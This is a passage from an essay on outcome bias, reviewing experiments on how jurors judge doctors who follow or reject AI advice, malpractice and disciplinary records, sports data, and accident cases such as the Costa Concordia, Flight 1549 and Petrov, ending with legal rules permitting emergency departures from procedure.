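All four groups gave the lowest rating to the physician who departed from both standard care and the AI's advice. But only the Americans in the first study rated this physician below the midpoint of 4. The German physicians gave an average rating of 5.31, so even after the patient came to harm, they mostly thought a careful colleague could have done the same.

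In the first American sample, going against the AI lowered the average rating by 1.22 points, and departing from standard care lowered it by 0.68. In the second, the drops were 0.42 and 0.29. Americans may have become less inclined to defer to AI advice, or the difference may come from how the researchers recruited and screened participants. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of their participants for failing comprehension checks, although including them did not change the overall pattern.

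Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the German physicians, like the Americans, took both standard care and the AI's advice into account. The evidence for this is weaker than it is for the laypeople. The German physicians' ratings differed by a statistically significant amount depending on whether the physician they were judging followed the AI, but not depending on whether the care was standard. With a sample of 248, the study could have missed a modest effect, so it is uncertain whether they gave standard care any separate weight.

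Norm theory offers one explanation for the influence of the AI's advice. If the physician rejects a recommendation and the patient then comes to harm, jurors can easily think "if only the doctor had listened". If the physician accepts it and the patient is harmed, jurors have to imagine a better treatment themselves. Tobia and colleagues describe the rejected advice as correct, but the physician had no way of knowing that when choosing the dose. The experiment has no version in which rejecting the advice turned out well, so it cannot separate this effect from a simpler belief that doctors should generally follow approved tools.

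Jurors also consider how carefully the doctor reached the decision. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment from March 2026 with 282 mock jurors. A radiologist misses a brain bleed that an AI system had flagged, and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result.

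The error and the injury were the same in both versions, so the jurors were evidently not judging by the result alone. An extra reading is a precaution, so it makes sense to give the radiologist some credit for it. But just over half of the jurors still found a breach, and without a version in which the patient was unharmed, it is impossible to tell how many of them were reacting to the brain damage.

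Information about error rates can also reduce blame. Medicine@Brown (2025) describes an earlier experiment by the same team, in which half the mock jurors sided with the patient when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed. The share fell to a third when jurors learned how often the AI was wrong when it cleared a scan. A larger share sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed. Its finding, like the rejected chemotherapy advice, gave jurors an obvious alternative to what the radiologist did.

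### Praise for a successful departure

None of these experiments shows people rating a successful departure above successful compliance. The survey of hospital staff shows only that a good result reduces the reaction against a violation. Nurses' score for reporting a colleague who violated the protocol fell from 4.15 to 3.15 when the patient did well, but it was still far above the 1.85 for a colleague who followed the protocol with the same result. The German physicians rated non-standard care about the same as standard care when the AI had advised each, but the patient came to harm in both cases.

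One reason may be that the researchers gave people little opportunity to praise anyone. Someone who admires a colleague's initiative can only answer "very unlikely" to a question about reporting them, the same answer they would give about a colleague who did nothing remarkable.

The departures in the stories also offered little benefit over following the procedure. The nurse who checks the blood alone saves time, but the patient would probably have had a safe transfusion even if she had waited for a colleague. By contrast, the divers on Piper Alpha look admirable largely because most of those who followed the muster instruction died. People care about what the rejected option would have brought. The students in Baron and Hershey's study thought better of a man who turned down a gamble when they learned that he would have lost it. A successful departure might therefore earn more praise than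 compliance when people can see that following the procedure would have ended in disaster.

A direct test could use the chemical plant. Participants would read that the panel is wrong 2% of the time and that waiting carries a 10% risk of a burst. The operator either skips the valve check or sends a colleague, and the vessel either survives or bursts. For each decision, some participants would not be told the result. Everyone would choose a response on a scale from dismissal to commendation, with "no action" in the middle. If success makes a departure seem heroic, an operator who skips the check and saves the vessel should score higher than one who saves it by following procedure, and higher than one who skips the check when the result is not given. Researchers could then lower the risk of waiting to 0.5%, which makes skipping the check the more dangerous choice, and see whether participants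 still commend the operator who skips it when the vessel survives.

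## Records of real rewards and penalties

The participants in these experiments lost nothing if they judged badly. Insurers, courts, employers and licensing boards can lose money or credibility, so they might be more careful. Researchers can use these institutions' records to check, but only if they have evidence, other than the harm that followed, of how good the decision to depart from procedure was.

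### Malpractice payments

The best-known evidence comes from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, in which doctors read thousands of New York hospital records from 1984 and judged which patients had been injured by their treatment and whether negligence was the cause. Brennan and colleagues followed up the malpractice claims from that sample in *Relation between Negligent Adverse Events and the Outcomes of Medical-Malpractice Litigation* (1996). Among the 46 closed claims, patients received money in 5 of the 9 where the reviewers had found negligence, 6 of the 13 where they had found an injury from treatment without negligence, and 10 of the 24 where they had found no injury from treatment. But seven of the eight patients with a permanent disability were paid, and disability was the only significant predictor of payment.

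This looks like outcome bias with real money at stake, but nine claims involving negligence are too few to support that conclusion. Five of the nine were paid, so the true payment rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 86%. Baker (2005), in *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions about the Validity of Medical Malpractice Claims*, found that a large body of research on closed claims contradicts the result, and that the legal system seems to filter out most of the weaker claims.

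A much larger study supports Baker. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) had doctors review 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. Patients received money in 73% of the claims where the reviewers found that an error had caused the injury, and in 28% of those where they found an injury but no error. The share rose steadily with the reviewers' confidence that there had been an error, from 19% when they saw little or no evidence of one to 84% when they were virtually certain.

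The match may be somewhat inflated, because the reviewers could see from the files how each case had ended. Studdert and colleagues told them to ignore this, but the experiments give little reason to think that people can. The reviewers also knew how badly each patient had been hurt, and in the experiment with swapped injuries, anaesthetists judged more harshly when the injury was worse. However, claims with and without errors differed little in injury severity, so severity alone can't explain the reviewers' verdicts.

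These trials show no sign that juries compensated patients out of sympathy for their injuries alone. Patients won 9% of trials where the reviewers had found no error and 43% where they had found one. Studdert and Mello (2007), in *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"*, report that a trial verdict was the strongest predictor that a patient with a good claim would get nothing. However, insurers may settle the claims they expect to lose, which would leave juries with the weaker ones.

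Severity still matters. The Center for Court Innovation (2014) examined malpractice cases in three New York City counties between 2002 and 2010 and found that the severity of the injury was strongly related to how cases ended and to the size of any award. Larger awards for worse injuries are not evidence of bias, because compensation is supposed to match the loss. Even the decision to pay can depend on severity without anyone thinking less of the doctor, so malpractice payments are a poor measure of blame. An insurer that gives a patient a 20% chance of winning $1 million at trial expects to lose $200,000, plus legal costs, which averaged about $113,000 for the trials in Studdert and colleagues' sample. It would therefore save money, on average, by settling for $150,000, even if its own experts thought the care was good. If the injury were minor, few lawyers would take the case on a 20% chance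 of winning.

### Shots that hit the post

To isolate the effect of luck, researchers need cases in which chance alone separated success from failure. Football has thousands of them. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, studied shots that hit the frame of the goal, and describe their method in The Conversation. It has four steps:

1. Keep only shots that hit a post or the crossbar. Whether such a shot bounces in or out depends on a few centimetres, which is finer than players can control. In this sample 2,387 went in and 10,679 stayed out.
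2. Match each goal with a miss taken from within 45 cm of the same spot, so that the two players had the same kind of chance.
3. Check that the scorers did not differ from the others in skill or performance. Gauriot and Page found no visible difference.
4. Compare how people treated the two groups afterwards. If the groups really are alike, the result must explain the difference.

Sports journalists gave the scorers much higher ratings for the match, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next one. A journalist could defend the ratings on the grounds that a goal is valuable however it comes about. The coaches' decision is harder to defend, because they need to know who will play well next, and the scorers did not go on to play better. This is also the clearest evidence so far that people reward luck, rather than merely going easier on someone whose risk paid off.

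The reward for good luck may depend on who has it. In *Skin Tone Penalties*, Woo-Mora and Kamel (2026) compared players who narrowly scored with players who narrowly missed, and found that scoring raised the ratings of light-skinned players more than those of players with darker skin.

### Coaches who barely lost

Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, similarly compared basketball coaches' decisions after close wins and close losses. A coach who judged a line-up only by how well the team played would change it gradually less often as the margin improved, with no sudden drop between a one-point loss and a one-point win. Price reports in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that data from more than 20,000 NBA games do show such a drop. Coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting players after a close loss than after a close win. Yet teams that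 lost by one point and teams that won by one had almost identical records over the five games before and the five games after, so the result gave almost no information about the quality of the line-up.

The researchers also looked at free throws, the unopposed shots that a player takes after a foul. A coach can't control how many of these the opponents make, and betting markets can't predict which team will be luckier with them, so the opponents' success rate should not affect the coach's choice of line-up. It had a small effect: the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up when opponents made 80% instead of 70%.

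An earlier version of the paper by Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011) covers American football and includes a model of the bias. A coach starts with some odds that his game plan is the right one and updates them on the score margin by Bayes' rule. A biased coach then counts the bare result a second time, although the margin already includes it. If k is the extra weight, then, leaving aside the chance that the best plan changes between games:

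- After a win: odds = prior odds × P(margin | right plan) ÷ P(margin | wrong plan) × k
- After a loss: odds = prior odds × P(margin | right plan) ÷ P(margin | wrong plan) ÷ k

An unbiased coach has a k of 1. Suppose a very close game should leave a coach 55% sure of his plan, and k is 1.5. He will be 65% sure after a win and 45% sure after a loss, so he keeps the plan if he won and drops it if he lost. In this model, outcome bias does the most damage after close games, because after a heavy defeat or an easy win the coach would usually make the same choice without the bias.

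These coaches were experts with their jobs at stake, but according to BYU News, their hasty changes lost each team about one extra game a season. *Replication* (2023) confirmed the pattern in the NBA and also found it in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, though in some cases it had weakened over time.

A coach may also change the line-up because he expects the owners to blame him for the loss, in which case some of the bias is the owners'. Lefgren and colleagues cite earlier work which found that football teams fire and retain coaches partly for results outside the coach's control, and that companies reward chief executives for rises in the share price that the executives did not cause.

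### Why accident records rarely allow this

The valve at the chemical plant corresponds to the goalpost in Gauriot and Page's comparison. To repeat that comparison at the plant, a researcher would need a list of every time an operator skipped the check, including the 98 in a hundred that did no harm, and a record of what the company did to each operator. But the company has no reason to open a file on an operator whose vessel survived, so the researcher would find only the two files on operators whose vessels failed and could not compare their treatment with that of the others.

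A longer list would not be enough, because reckless departures cause harm more often than careful ones. The operators in the harmful cases will have behaved worse on average, so some of the extra punishment will be deserved. Football avoids this problem because thousands of nearly identical shots hit the post. Accidents are rare and differ in many ways at once, and few have a measure like a score margin that shows which ones only just went wrong. Airlines that routinely download flight data probably have the closest equivalent, since the recorder captures a badly flown approach whether or not the landing is safe. They would still have to release records of how they dealt with the pilots.

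### Disciplinary and licensing records

Some licensing data include both harmful and less harmful cases. *Characteristics of complaints resulting in disciplinary actions against Danish GPs* (Birkeland, Christensen and colleagues, 2013) examined all 571 decisions that Denmark's complaints board made about general practitioners in 2007. A committee of two doctors, two members of the public and a judge as chair decided each case. It disciplined the doctor in 22% of decisions. Discipline was not more likely in the 64 cases where the patient had died. If anything, the odds were lower, at 0.69 times those in other cases, but the plausible range runs from 0.33 to 1.45.

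This is some evidence against a strong effect of results on an experienced tribunal. But the study had no independent rating of the care, and did not establish that the doctor's decisions had caused the deaths. The cases also reached the board only because someone complained, and that can hide a bias completely. In this invented example, a board always punishes harm more:

| | Disciplined if careful | Disciplined if reckless | Share of cases that are reckless | Disciplined overall |
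|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient harmed | 30% | 80% | 50% | 55% |
| Patient unharmed | 10% | 60% | 90% | 55% |

For the same conduct, harm raises the chance of discipline by 20 percentage points. But patients who come to no harm mostly complain about reckless doctors, while bereaved families also complain about careful ones. This difference in complaints cancels out the effect of harm, so a researcher who sees only the last column will conclude that the board ignores outcomes. With other numbers, the same selection could make a bias look larger than it is.

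*Abuse of power in the disciplinary actions of a state psychology licensing board* covers 65 cases that an American board heard between 2000 and 2020. Psychologists whose clients suffered or risked more harm tended to be excluded from practice for longer, but the correlation was only small to moderate. Punishment was consistent at the highest level of harm or risk and close to random at the lower levels. The measure combines harm with the risk of harm, so it cannot separate punishment for a risky decision from punishment for its result.

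The Texas Board of Nursing's *Taxonomy of Error Root Cause Analysis of Practice-responsibility* describes a US national database of nursing errors, with details of the nurse, the patient, the team and the workplace. The database could support better comparisons, but its cases come from nursing boards, so it too leaves out departures that nobody reported.

Clinicians seem to expect discipline to follow harm. In *The impact of medical errors on healthcare professionals*, about 6% of American respondents expected formal discipline after a minor procedural error, compared with 60% after a fatal medication error. But the errors differed in more than their outcomes, and the figures measure expected rather than actual discipline.

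The missing record would cover cases of one kind of departure, some harmful and some not, and would include the penalty and a rating of the decision by someone who did not know the result. Even serious harm often does not appear in the files. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) estimated that negligence injured 27,179 hospital patients in New York State in a year when patients there filed 3,570 malpractice claims. Most of the claims they examined did not involve a negligent injury, so the proportion of negligently injured patients who filed claims was even lower than those totals suggest.

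### Blame and hidden mistakes

Some cases are missing because people conceal them. Sloof, Tait and van de Ven (2026), in *The Honesty Penalty*, suspected that people would hide costly mistakes most, because those attract the most blame. They began with a vignette in which 243 participants imagined managing a factory where a mechanic makes a servicing mistake and admits it, which saves $400 of the day's profit. A day without mistakes would have earned either $600 or $10,000. The mistake and the $400 were the same in both versions, but when the lost profit was larger, average blame rose from 4.6 to 5.2 on a nine-point scale and the mechanic's average bonus fell from $874 to $674.

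The effect disappeared when people played for real money. In the first laboratory experiment, 264 participants formed teams of a manager and two workers. The workers did simple tasks that are easy to get wrong. A worker who made a mistake could admit it, and the manager could then switch to a safe project that paid everyone €4. If the manager chose the ambitious project instead, everyone got €2 if there was any mistake. Without mistakes, that project usually paid €10 in one condition and €20 in the other. Managers could then fine the workers at no cost to themselves.

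Workers hid 33% of their mistakes when €10 was at stake and 35% when €20 was. Managers did not fine workers significantly more for admitting the costlier mistakes. A second experiment with 144 people raised the maximum fine and compared stakes of €8 and €40. Again, neither fines nor hiding differed significantly.

This is a reason not to assume that vignette results carry over to real penalties. Sloof and colleagues suggest that managers may have seen that a larger loss does not make an honest slip more culpable. But the sums were small, and nobody's career was at risk. The workers also made only slips, and deliberate departures from procedure might provoke more anger.

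In the first experiment, managers fined teams less when someone admitted a mistake than when the ambitious project failed and nobody had admitted one, but honesty was costly for the individual. A worker who was the only one to admit a mistake was fined €0.54 on average, while one who had also made a mistake but let a teammate confess alone was fined €0.09. Admitting a mistake was still worth it because the safe project paid €2 more, yet workers hid about a third of their mistakes. In both experiments they hid more as the rounds went on, from roughly 30% at the start to 45% by the last round.

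## Cases in which praise or blame followed the result

Disciplinary records show who was penalized but seldom what that person knew at the time. Accident investigators often reconstruct this minute by minute from voice recorders, logs and interviews. Their reports let a reader consider whether a departure from procedure would have received the same verdict if it had ended differently. The ideal test would be two identical departures with opposite outcomes, and the closest example involves a cruise ship.

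### Two passes of Giglio

On the night of 14 August 2011 the Costa Concordia changed course to sail close to Giglio, an island off Tuscany, as a greeting to the people ashore. Nobody was hurt, and the island's mayor thanked the captain, according to a SeaNews headline listed by the GeoGarage blog (2012). On 13 January 2012 the ship made another close pass, hit the Scole rocks and capsized, and 32 people died. In the same headline, which the blog listed a few days after the wreck, the mayor denied that such greetings were a practice. Ten years after the wreck ANSA (2022), the Italian news agency, reported that the captain, Francesco Schettino, was serving 16 years for multiple manslaughter.

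The chief executive of Costa, the ship's owner, told reporters that the company and the local maritime authority had approved the August route, and that the ship had stayed at least 500 metres from the coast. Costa said the January route was unauthorised and that the company had known nothing about it. The shipping newspaper Lloyd's List then checked the tracking data, and its article, reprinted in Informa's *Lloyd's List breaks global story on Costa Concordia cruise ship*, put the August pass within 230 metres of the coast. The approved August route ran closer to the shore than the January one, and both came within 200 metres of the point of impact.

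| | 14 August 2011 | 13 January 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Night | Night |
| Distance from shore | 230 m by tracking data; at least 500 m according to Costa | Slightly farther out than in August, by the same data |
| Approval | From Costa and the maritime authority, according to Costa | None, according to Costa |
| Speed | Not reported | About 16 knots |
| Chart in use | Not reported | 1:100,000, too coarse for sailing so close inshore |
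| Harm | None | 32 dead, 157 injured |
| Reaction | Thanks from the mayor, reportedly | 16 years in prison for the captain |

Approval is the largest known difference. It should matter, because a company reviewing a route can check it against a good chart. But if Costa believed the ship had stayed 500 metres out when it had come within 230, the review did not control where the ship went.

The gaps in the August column are a bigger problem. Italy's Marine Casualties Investigative Body, in *Cruise Ship Costa Concordia*, found many faults in the January pass. Schettino planned to pass half a mile offshore at night, using a small-scale chart even though a more detailed one existed. He made a wide, gentle turn towards a dark and almost uninhabited stretch of coast. Visitors on the bridge and a phone call distracted him, and none of his officers seems to have warned him or urged him to turn faster.

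All of those faults preceded the collision, and a reviewer could have found them even if the ship had cleared the rocks by ten metres. Much of the blame is therefore fair even on what was known at the time. It is less clear that the captain deserved the mayor's thanks in August. If that pass involved a similar chart, speed and lookout, the ship got through safely by luck. Accident investigators had no reason to check, because nothing went wrong.

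The comparison is also flawed because Schettino's reputation depends heavily on what he did after the collision. The ship hit the rocks at 21:45. By about 22:01 he knew that three adjacent compartments were flooding, yet at 22:14 the crew told the rescue authority only that the ship had a blackout. The crew raised the general alarm at 22:33 and gave the order to abandon ship at 22:54. By 00:36 Schettino had left the ship, though about 80 people were still on board. The Italian press called him "captain coward" for leaving. The August captain had no collision to deal with, so the pass alone cannot explain why one captain was thanked and the other went to prison.

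By law, the Italian investigators were not supposed to determine responsibility, but they described the master's "unconventional behaviour" as the main cause of the shipwreck.

### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009 US Airways Flight 1549 struck a flock of Canada geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust at about 3,000 feet. Three and a half minutes later Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the Airbus on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived, five with serious injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, examined the crew's choices in detail in *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), a rare official review of departures from procedure that ended well.

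The airline's procedure was a three-page checklist that Airbus had written for engine failures above 20,000 feet, when a crew has time to attempt a restart. The eleventh step was to start the auxiliary power unit, a small generator that can replace the electricity from the engines. The crew ran out of time after the ninth step, but Sullenberger had started the unit immediately after the bird strike, without waiting for the checklist. This secured the electrical supply and kept the flight computers in the mode that prevents a stall. The NTSB called the step critical and noted that the crew would never have reached it by following the checklist in order.

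This departure was easy to approve of because starting the generator early gave up no safeguard and ruled out no other option. Probably no one would have objected even if the generator had turned out not to matter. The operator at the chemical plant, by contrast, skips a check that might have revealed an open valve.

Sullenberger's choice of flap setting was more debatable. The part of the checklist that the crew never reached called for a larger setting than the one he chose. He explained that more flap would have added drag without lowering the stalling speed much, and that he wanted enough energy to slow the descent just before touchdown. The NTSB noted that the larger setting would have let the aircraft fly more slowly, but judged his choice reasonable given his experience, how he saw the situation at the time and the little guidance he had.

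The NTSB was similarly lenient about Sullenberger's airspeed. He believed he had kept safely above the minimum, but the flight recorder showed the aircraft 15 to 19 knots below it for the last 200 feet, which contributed to a hard touchdown and damage to the fuselage. The NTSB attributed the error partly to stress and an overwhelming workload. Both explanations would have been just as true if people had drowned, though they might have been less readily accepted.

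The best-known question is whether he should have returned to an airport. The investigators had pilots try it in a simulator, and 15 attempts produced usable data. In eight of them the pilot turned towards an airport at once and landed successfully: five of seven at LaGuardia's runway 13, two of six at runway 22 and one of two at Teterboro in New Jersey. But these pilots knew what was coming, whereas a real crew needs time to realise that both engines have failed and to choose where to go. When the investigators added a 35-second delay, the attempt failed.

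They concluded that ditching had offered the best chance of survival. But MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010), published the day the board adopted its report, said that tests showed Sullenberger could have made it back safely. That was true only for a pilot who turned back immediately. Airbus also considered a return technically feasible but agreed with the decision to ditch.

A single delayed run is weak evidence, but the case for ditching does not depend on it. If a failed return and a failed ditching would each kill everyone on board, the better choice is the one more likely to succeed. The simulator pilots got back 53% of the time under unrealistically good conditions, so ditching needed only a slightly better than even chance of success. A failed return could also have killed people in Manhattan. Sullenberger did not have these figures, but he told investigators that turning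 back would have been an "irrevocable choice", since he could not have reached the river once he had committed to a runway.

Luck also contributed to the outcome. According to the FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* (2025), the aircraft happened to carry rafts for long flights over water, although this route did not require them. About 64 people used the rafts, and rescuers were close by. Without rafts, the same decisions might have led to deaths. The NTSB's reasons for approving of the captain would still have applied, but nobody can know whether the NTSB would have found them as persuasive.

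### United 232 and Tokaimura

On 19 July 1989 the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. The manufacturer had considered the loss of all three so unlikely that no procedure existed for it. Captain Al Haynes and his crew, helped by an off-duty instructor who worked the throttles, steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. The aircraft broke up on landing at Sioux City, Iowa, and 112 of the 296 people on board died.

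Investigators had other pilots attempt the landing in a simulator and concluded that nobody could have brought the damaged aircraft down safely. They commended the crew, who have been heroes in aviation ever since. People evidently compare the result with what they think would have happened otherwise, rather than judging by the number of deaths alone. In this case, the alternative was the death of everyone on board.

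At the Tokaimura fuel plant in Japan, the licensed procedure for preparing a uranium solution used equipment shaped to prevent a nuclear chain reaction and limited each batch to 2.4 kg of uranium. To save time, three workers mixed the solution in steel buckets and poured about 16 kg of uranium in solution into a wide tank. A chain reaction began on 30 September 1999, and two of the workers died of radiation sickness. A court later convicted six employees of the company, including the surviving worker, and gave them suspended sentences.

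The company had been using the buckets for years and had written them into an internal manual without the regulator's approval. Nobody was punished while the solution stayed below the danger point. Pouring it into the wide tank was new and far more dangerous, so the change in verdict reflected both the greater danger and the bad result.

Besnard and Greathead base their defence of some violations on these two events. They judge violations largely by the accuracy of the operators' mental model, meaning the operators' understanding of how the system works and what their actions will do to it. Haynes's crew worked out how the aircraft responded to thrust and corrected themselves as they went. The workers at Tokaimura had little training in what makes uranium solution dangerous and did not know that the shape of the tank mattered.

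This standard is useful because it concerns what people understood before the result. But a reviewer can easily apply it backwards, inferring from the accident that the understanding was poor. It also does not settle the question of blame. Workers whose employer never taught them about chain reactions may have had a badly wrong mental model and still have acted as most people would with the same training. United 232 is also an awkward comparison, since in Reason's scheme the crew improvised where there was no rule.

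### A conviction without harm

Captain Glen Stewart would have kept his job if he had been judged only on the result. On 21 November 1989 he was flying a British Airways 747 with 255 passengers from Bahrain to London, where fog covered Heathrow. In fog, the autopilots follow radio beams down to the runway. According to *The November Oscar Incident*, by the journalist Stephan Wilkinson, the rules seem to have required the crew to abandon the approach below 1,000 feet unless the autopilots were tracking the beams perfectly. Stewart continued the approach even though the autopilots were wandering from side to side.

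At 125 feet, with no runway in sight, Stewart began to climb away, but so gently that the aircraft sank to 75 feet. According to SKYbrary's *B741, British Airways, London Heathrow UK, 1989* (2022), the aircraft came within 12 feet of a hotel. An eyewitness quoted in Aviation Safety Network's *Incident Boeing 747-136 G-AWNO* remembered the thrust rocking a bus near the airport fence. Stewart landed on his second attempt, without injuries or damage.

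Stewart had known a good deal about the risks. His co-pilot was ill with gastroenteritis and not qualified for landings in thick fog. British Airways had given the co-pilot special permission to take part, but Stewart had not mentioned the illness and nobody had asked. Headwinds had used extra fuel. The flight engineer had suggested diverting to Manchester, where the weather was better, and Stewart was about to do so when Heathrow cleared him to approach. He also had reasons to continue. One pilot told Wilkinson that a diversion would have cost the airline at least $30,000, and that Stewart probably expected the autopilots to settle down.

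British Airways demoted Stewart to first officer. The Civil Aviation Authority barred him from commanding airliners and then prosecuted him. In May 1991 a jury found him guilty, by ten votes to two, of negligently endangering the aircraft and the people in it, but not guilty of endangering people on the ground. The prosecution wanted a prison sentence and £45,000 in costs, but the judge fined him £2,000 and ordered him to pay £1,500 in costs. SKYbrary and Wilkinson report that he appealed and lost, although David Connett reported in *Pilot in near miss found dead in car* (1992) that Stewart did not appeal. Stewart, who called himself a scapegoat, had resigned in 1990. He died by suicide in December 1992.

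The case shows that institutions sometimes punish risk even when it does no harm. The offence was endangerment, so the prosecution did not have to prove that anyone was harmed. Many professional pilots told Wilkinson that they would have abandoned the approach, which suggests that the criticism did not depend on hindsight.

Yet who came under scrutiny still depended on the result. Wilkinson writes that if the approach had worked, "nobody would ever have heard of November Oscar", the aircraft involved. Two other landings that morning support him. In one, before the wind changed, another captain landed on the opposite runway in visibility below the legal limit, after fog hid the runway in the last seconds. The captain told Wilkinson about the landing, and Wilkinson mentions no penalty. That captain was already committed to landing, which makes his departure from procedure easier to defend than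 Stewart's.

The other landing was Stewart's own. Before his second approach, he announced that he would land however low he had to descend before seeing the runway. No manual authorised this, although Wilkinson says many pilots would do the same when critically short of fuel. The passengers applauded at touchdown, and the charges arose from the first approach.

A near miss therefore seems to count as a failure if it is frightening enough and enough people witness it. The pilots in Walmsley and Gilbey's experiment rated close calls much like uneventful flights. However, they read about people who had flown into cloud and out again unseen, whereas Stewart's near miss set off car alarms in a hotel car park.

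Harm also affected who investigated. The government's accident investigators would normally have examined an incident this serious, but they were busy with two major fatal accidents. The airline and the regulator investigated instead, and both had decisions to defend. British Airways had granted the permission under a provision that the regulator should never have allowed, according to one of Stewart's advisers. The airline stopped granting such permissions six weeks after the incident.

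### Petrov and Yoshida

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov departed from his instructions, turned out to be right and received no reward. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. His instructions were to pass such warnings up the chain of command, but he reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, that the system was new, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warnings.

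Petrov said his superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for failing to keep up the log during the alarm. He received no reward because, he said, honouring him would have meant punishing the people responsible for the faulty system. After the incident became public in the 1990s, organisations abroad gave him prizes as the man who saved the world. Russian officials have disputed that description, because the warning would have needed confirmation from other sources before anyone launched a counterstrike.

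Petrov said decades later that he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. Calling a false alarm was defensible even at those odds, because the two possible mistakes were very unequal. If he wrongly dismissed a real attack, his superiors would lose a few minutes before radar picked up the missiles, but if he wrongly confirmed a false one, he might help to start a nuclear war. His decision would have been equally defensible if the missiles had been real, though it is very unlikely that anyone would then have given him a prize. Much of the story rests on his own recollections, so the evidence about what he knew is weaker than a flight recorder's.

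Masao Yoshida managed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant during the disaster of March 2011. His company, TEPCO, told him to stop pumping seawater into a reactor because the prime minister had not yet approved it. Yoshida quietly told his staff to carry on, then announced over the video link that he was stopping. The supposed pause became public in May, and on the 26th TEPCO announced that the pumping had never stopped. The company accepted that continuing had been technically right, but reprimanded him for not reporting it. Much of the public regarded him as a hero, and the former prime minister, Naoto Kan, paid tribute to him when he died in 2013.

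TEPCO's position is more coherent than it may look, because a reviewer can find that a manager was right to keep cooling a reactor and wrong to deceive the people coordinating the response. The heroic version also depends on a result that Yoshida may not have achieved, since TEPCO's later analysis indicated that most of the fuel in that reactor had melted before the seawater went in. His refusal to stop the water was still sound, because he could not see inside the reactor and stopping could only have made matters worse.

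In both cases the employer had an interest in how the decision was judged. Praising Petrov would have exposed a defective warning system, and praising Yoshida without reservation would have invited other managers to ignore head office. An organisation may withhold a reward for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the decision or its result.

### Mann Gulch

People disagreed about how the departure had ended at Mann Gulch in Montana, unlike in the earlier cases. On 5 August 1949 a grass fire was overtaking a crew of smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote areas. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, lit a second fire in the grass ahead of him, stepped into the patch it had burned and called to his men to follow. Their training had not covered this, and none of them joined him. The main fire passed around Dodge and left him almost unhurt. Thirteen men died, and two others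 escaped over the ridge.

The Forest Service's board of review credited Dodge and concluded that all the men might have lived if they had followed him. Henry Thol, a retired forest ranger whose son had died, accused Dodge of lighting a fire that had caught the men or cut off their escape.

The board could point to Dodge's survival in the ashes, and Thol to the deaths of the men on the slope above. They disagreed partly about where the second fire had gone, but knowing the full path of both fires would not settle whether Dodge decided well. He had perhaps a minute and knew that the main fire would reach his crew before most of them could reach the ridge. He could not know that the men would run past him. A fairer criticism, based on what he knew, might be that he should have expected some of them to refuse, because he had no time to explain an idea they had never heard of. That lack of time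 is also his best defence. Firefighters have since learned about escape fires in training, so a foreman who lit one today would be following a recognised last resort.

### Why the cases cannot be counted

These cases show that the verdict on a kind of departure can reverse when the result changes. Sailing close to Giglio and using buckets for uranium solution met with thanks or indifference until people died. The cases cannot show how often this happens. Writers remember Sullenberger and Schettino because their stories are dramatic, and anyone who collects stories of reversed verdicts will find some. Stewart and Petrov are no more representative, since they became famous partly for being exceptions. The ordinary cases would be the other ships that passed close to an island and the other crews that continued through fog, most of which left no record.

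No two of the acts matched exactly, either. The August pass had approval, the tank at Tokaimura was new, and the captain who landed in fog before Stewart had less time to change his mind. Someone who thinks a harsh verdict was fair can nearly always point to a difference like these to justify it, and will sometimes be right.

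## Legal and organisational standards that judge by what was known at the time

Disputes about whether two departures from procedure were alike are easier to settle if people have agreed on a standard before anything goes wrong. Some industries let operators break rules in an emergency, under conditions stated in advance. In several areas of law, courts are supposed to disregard anything the defendant could not have known.

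### Permission given in advance

American pilots have one of the broadest permissions to depart from procedure. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, a pilot in an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action may deviate from any of the general flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The pilot needs no approval and must send a written report only if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one. The FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) adds that a pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must tell the controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance. Section 121.557 of the same code extends the permission to prescribed operating procedures for airline captains and lets them take any action they consider necessary under the circumstances.

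Until 1983, staff at American nuclear plants could not lawfully depart in any circumstances from the technical specifications in their plant's licence, which set operating limits and required actions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1982) proposed changing this after the accident at Three Mile Island. Operators there needed to isolate the accumulators, pressurised tanks of emergency cooling water, to keep nitrogen out of the reactor core. The specifications prohibited this while pressure in the cooling system was still high, because nobody had foreseen the need.

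The rule that followed, 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y), is stricter than the pilots' rule. A plant may take reasonable action that departs from its licence only in an emergency, when the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no permitted action offering adequate protection is "immediately apparent". A licensed senior operator, or someone more senior, must approve the departure first. The plant must then notify the regulator within an hour, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, and the NRC's reporting guidance also requires a written report. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* sets the same conditions for plants licensed under a newer part of the code.

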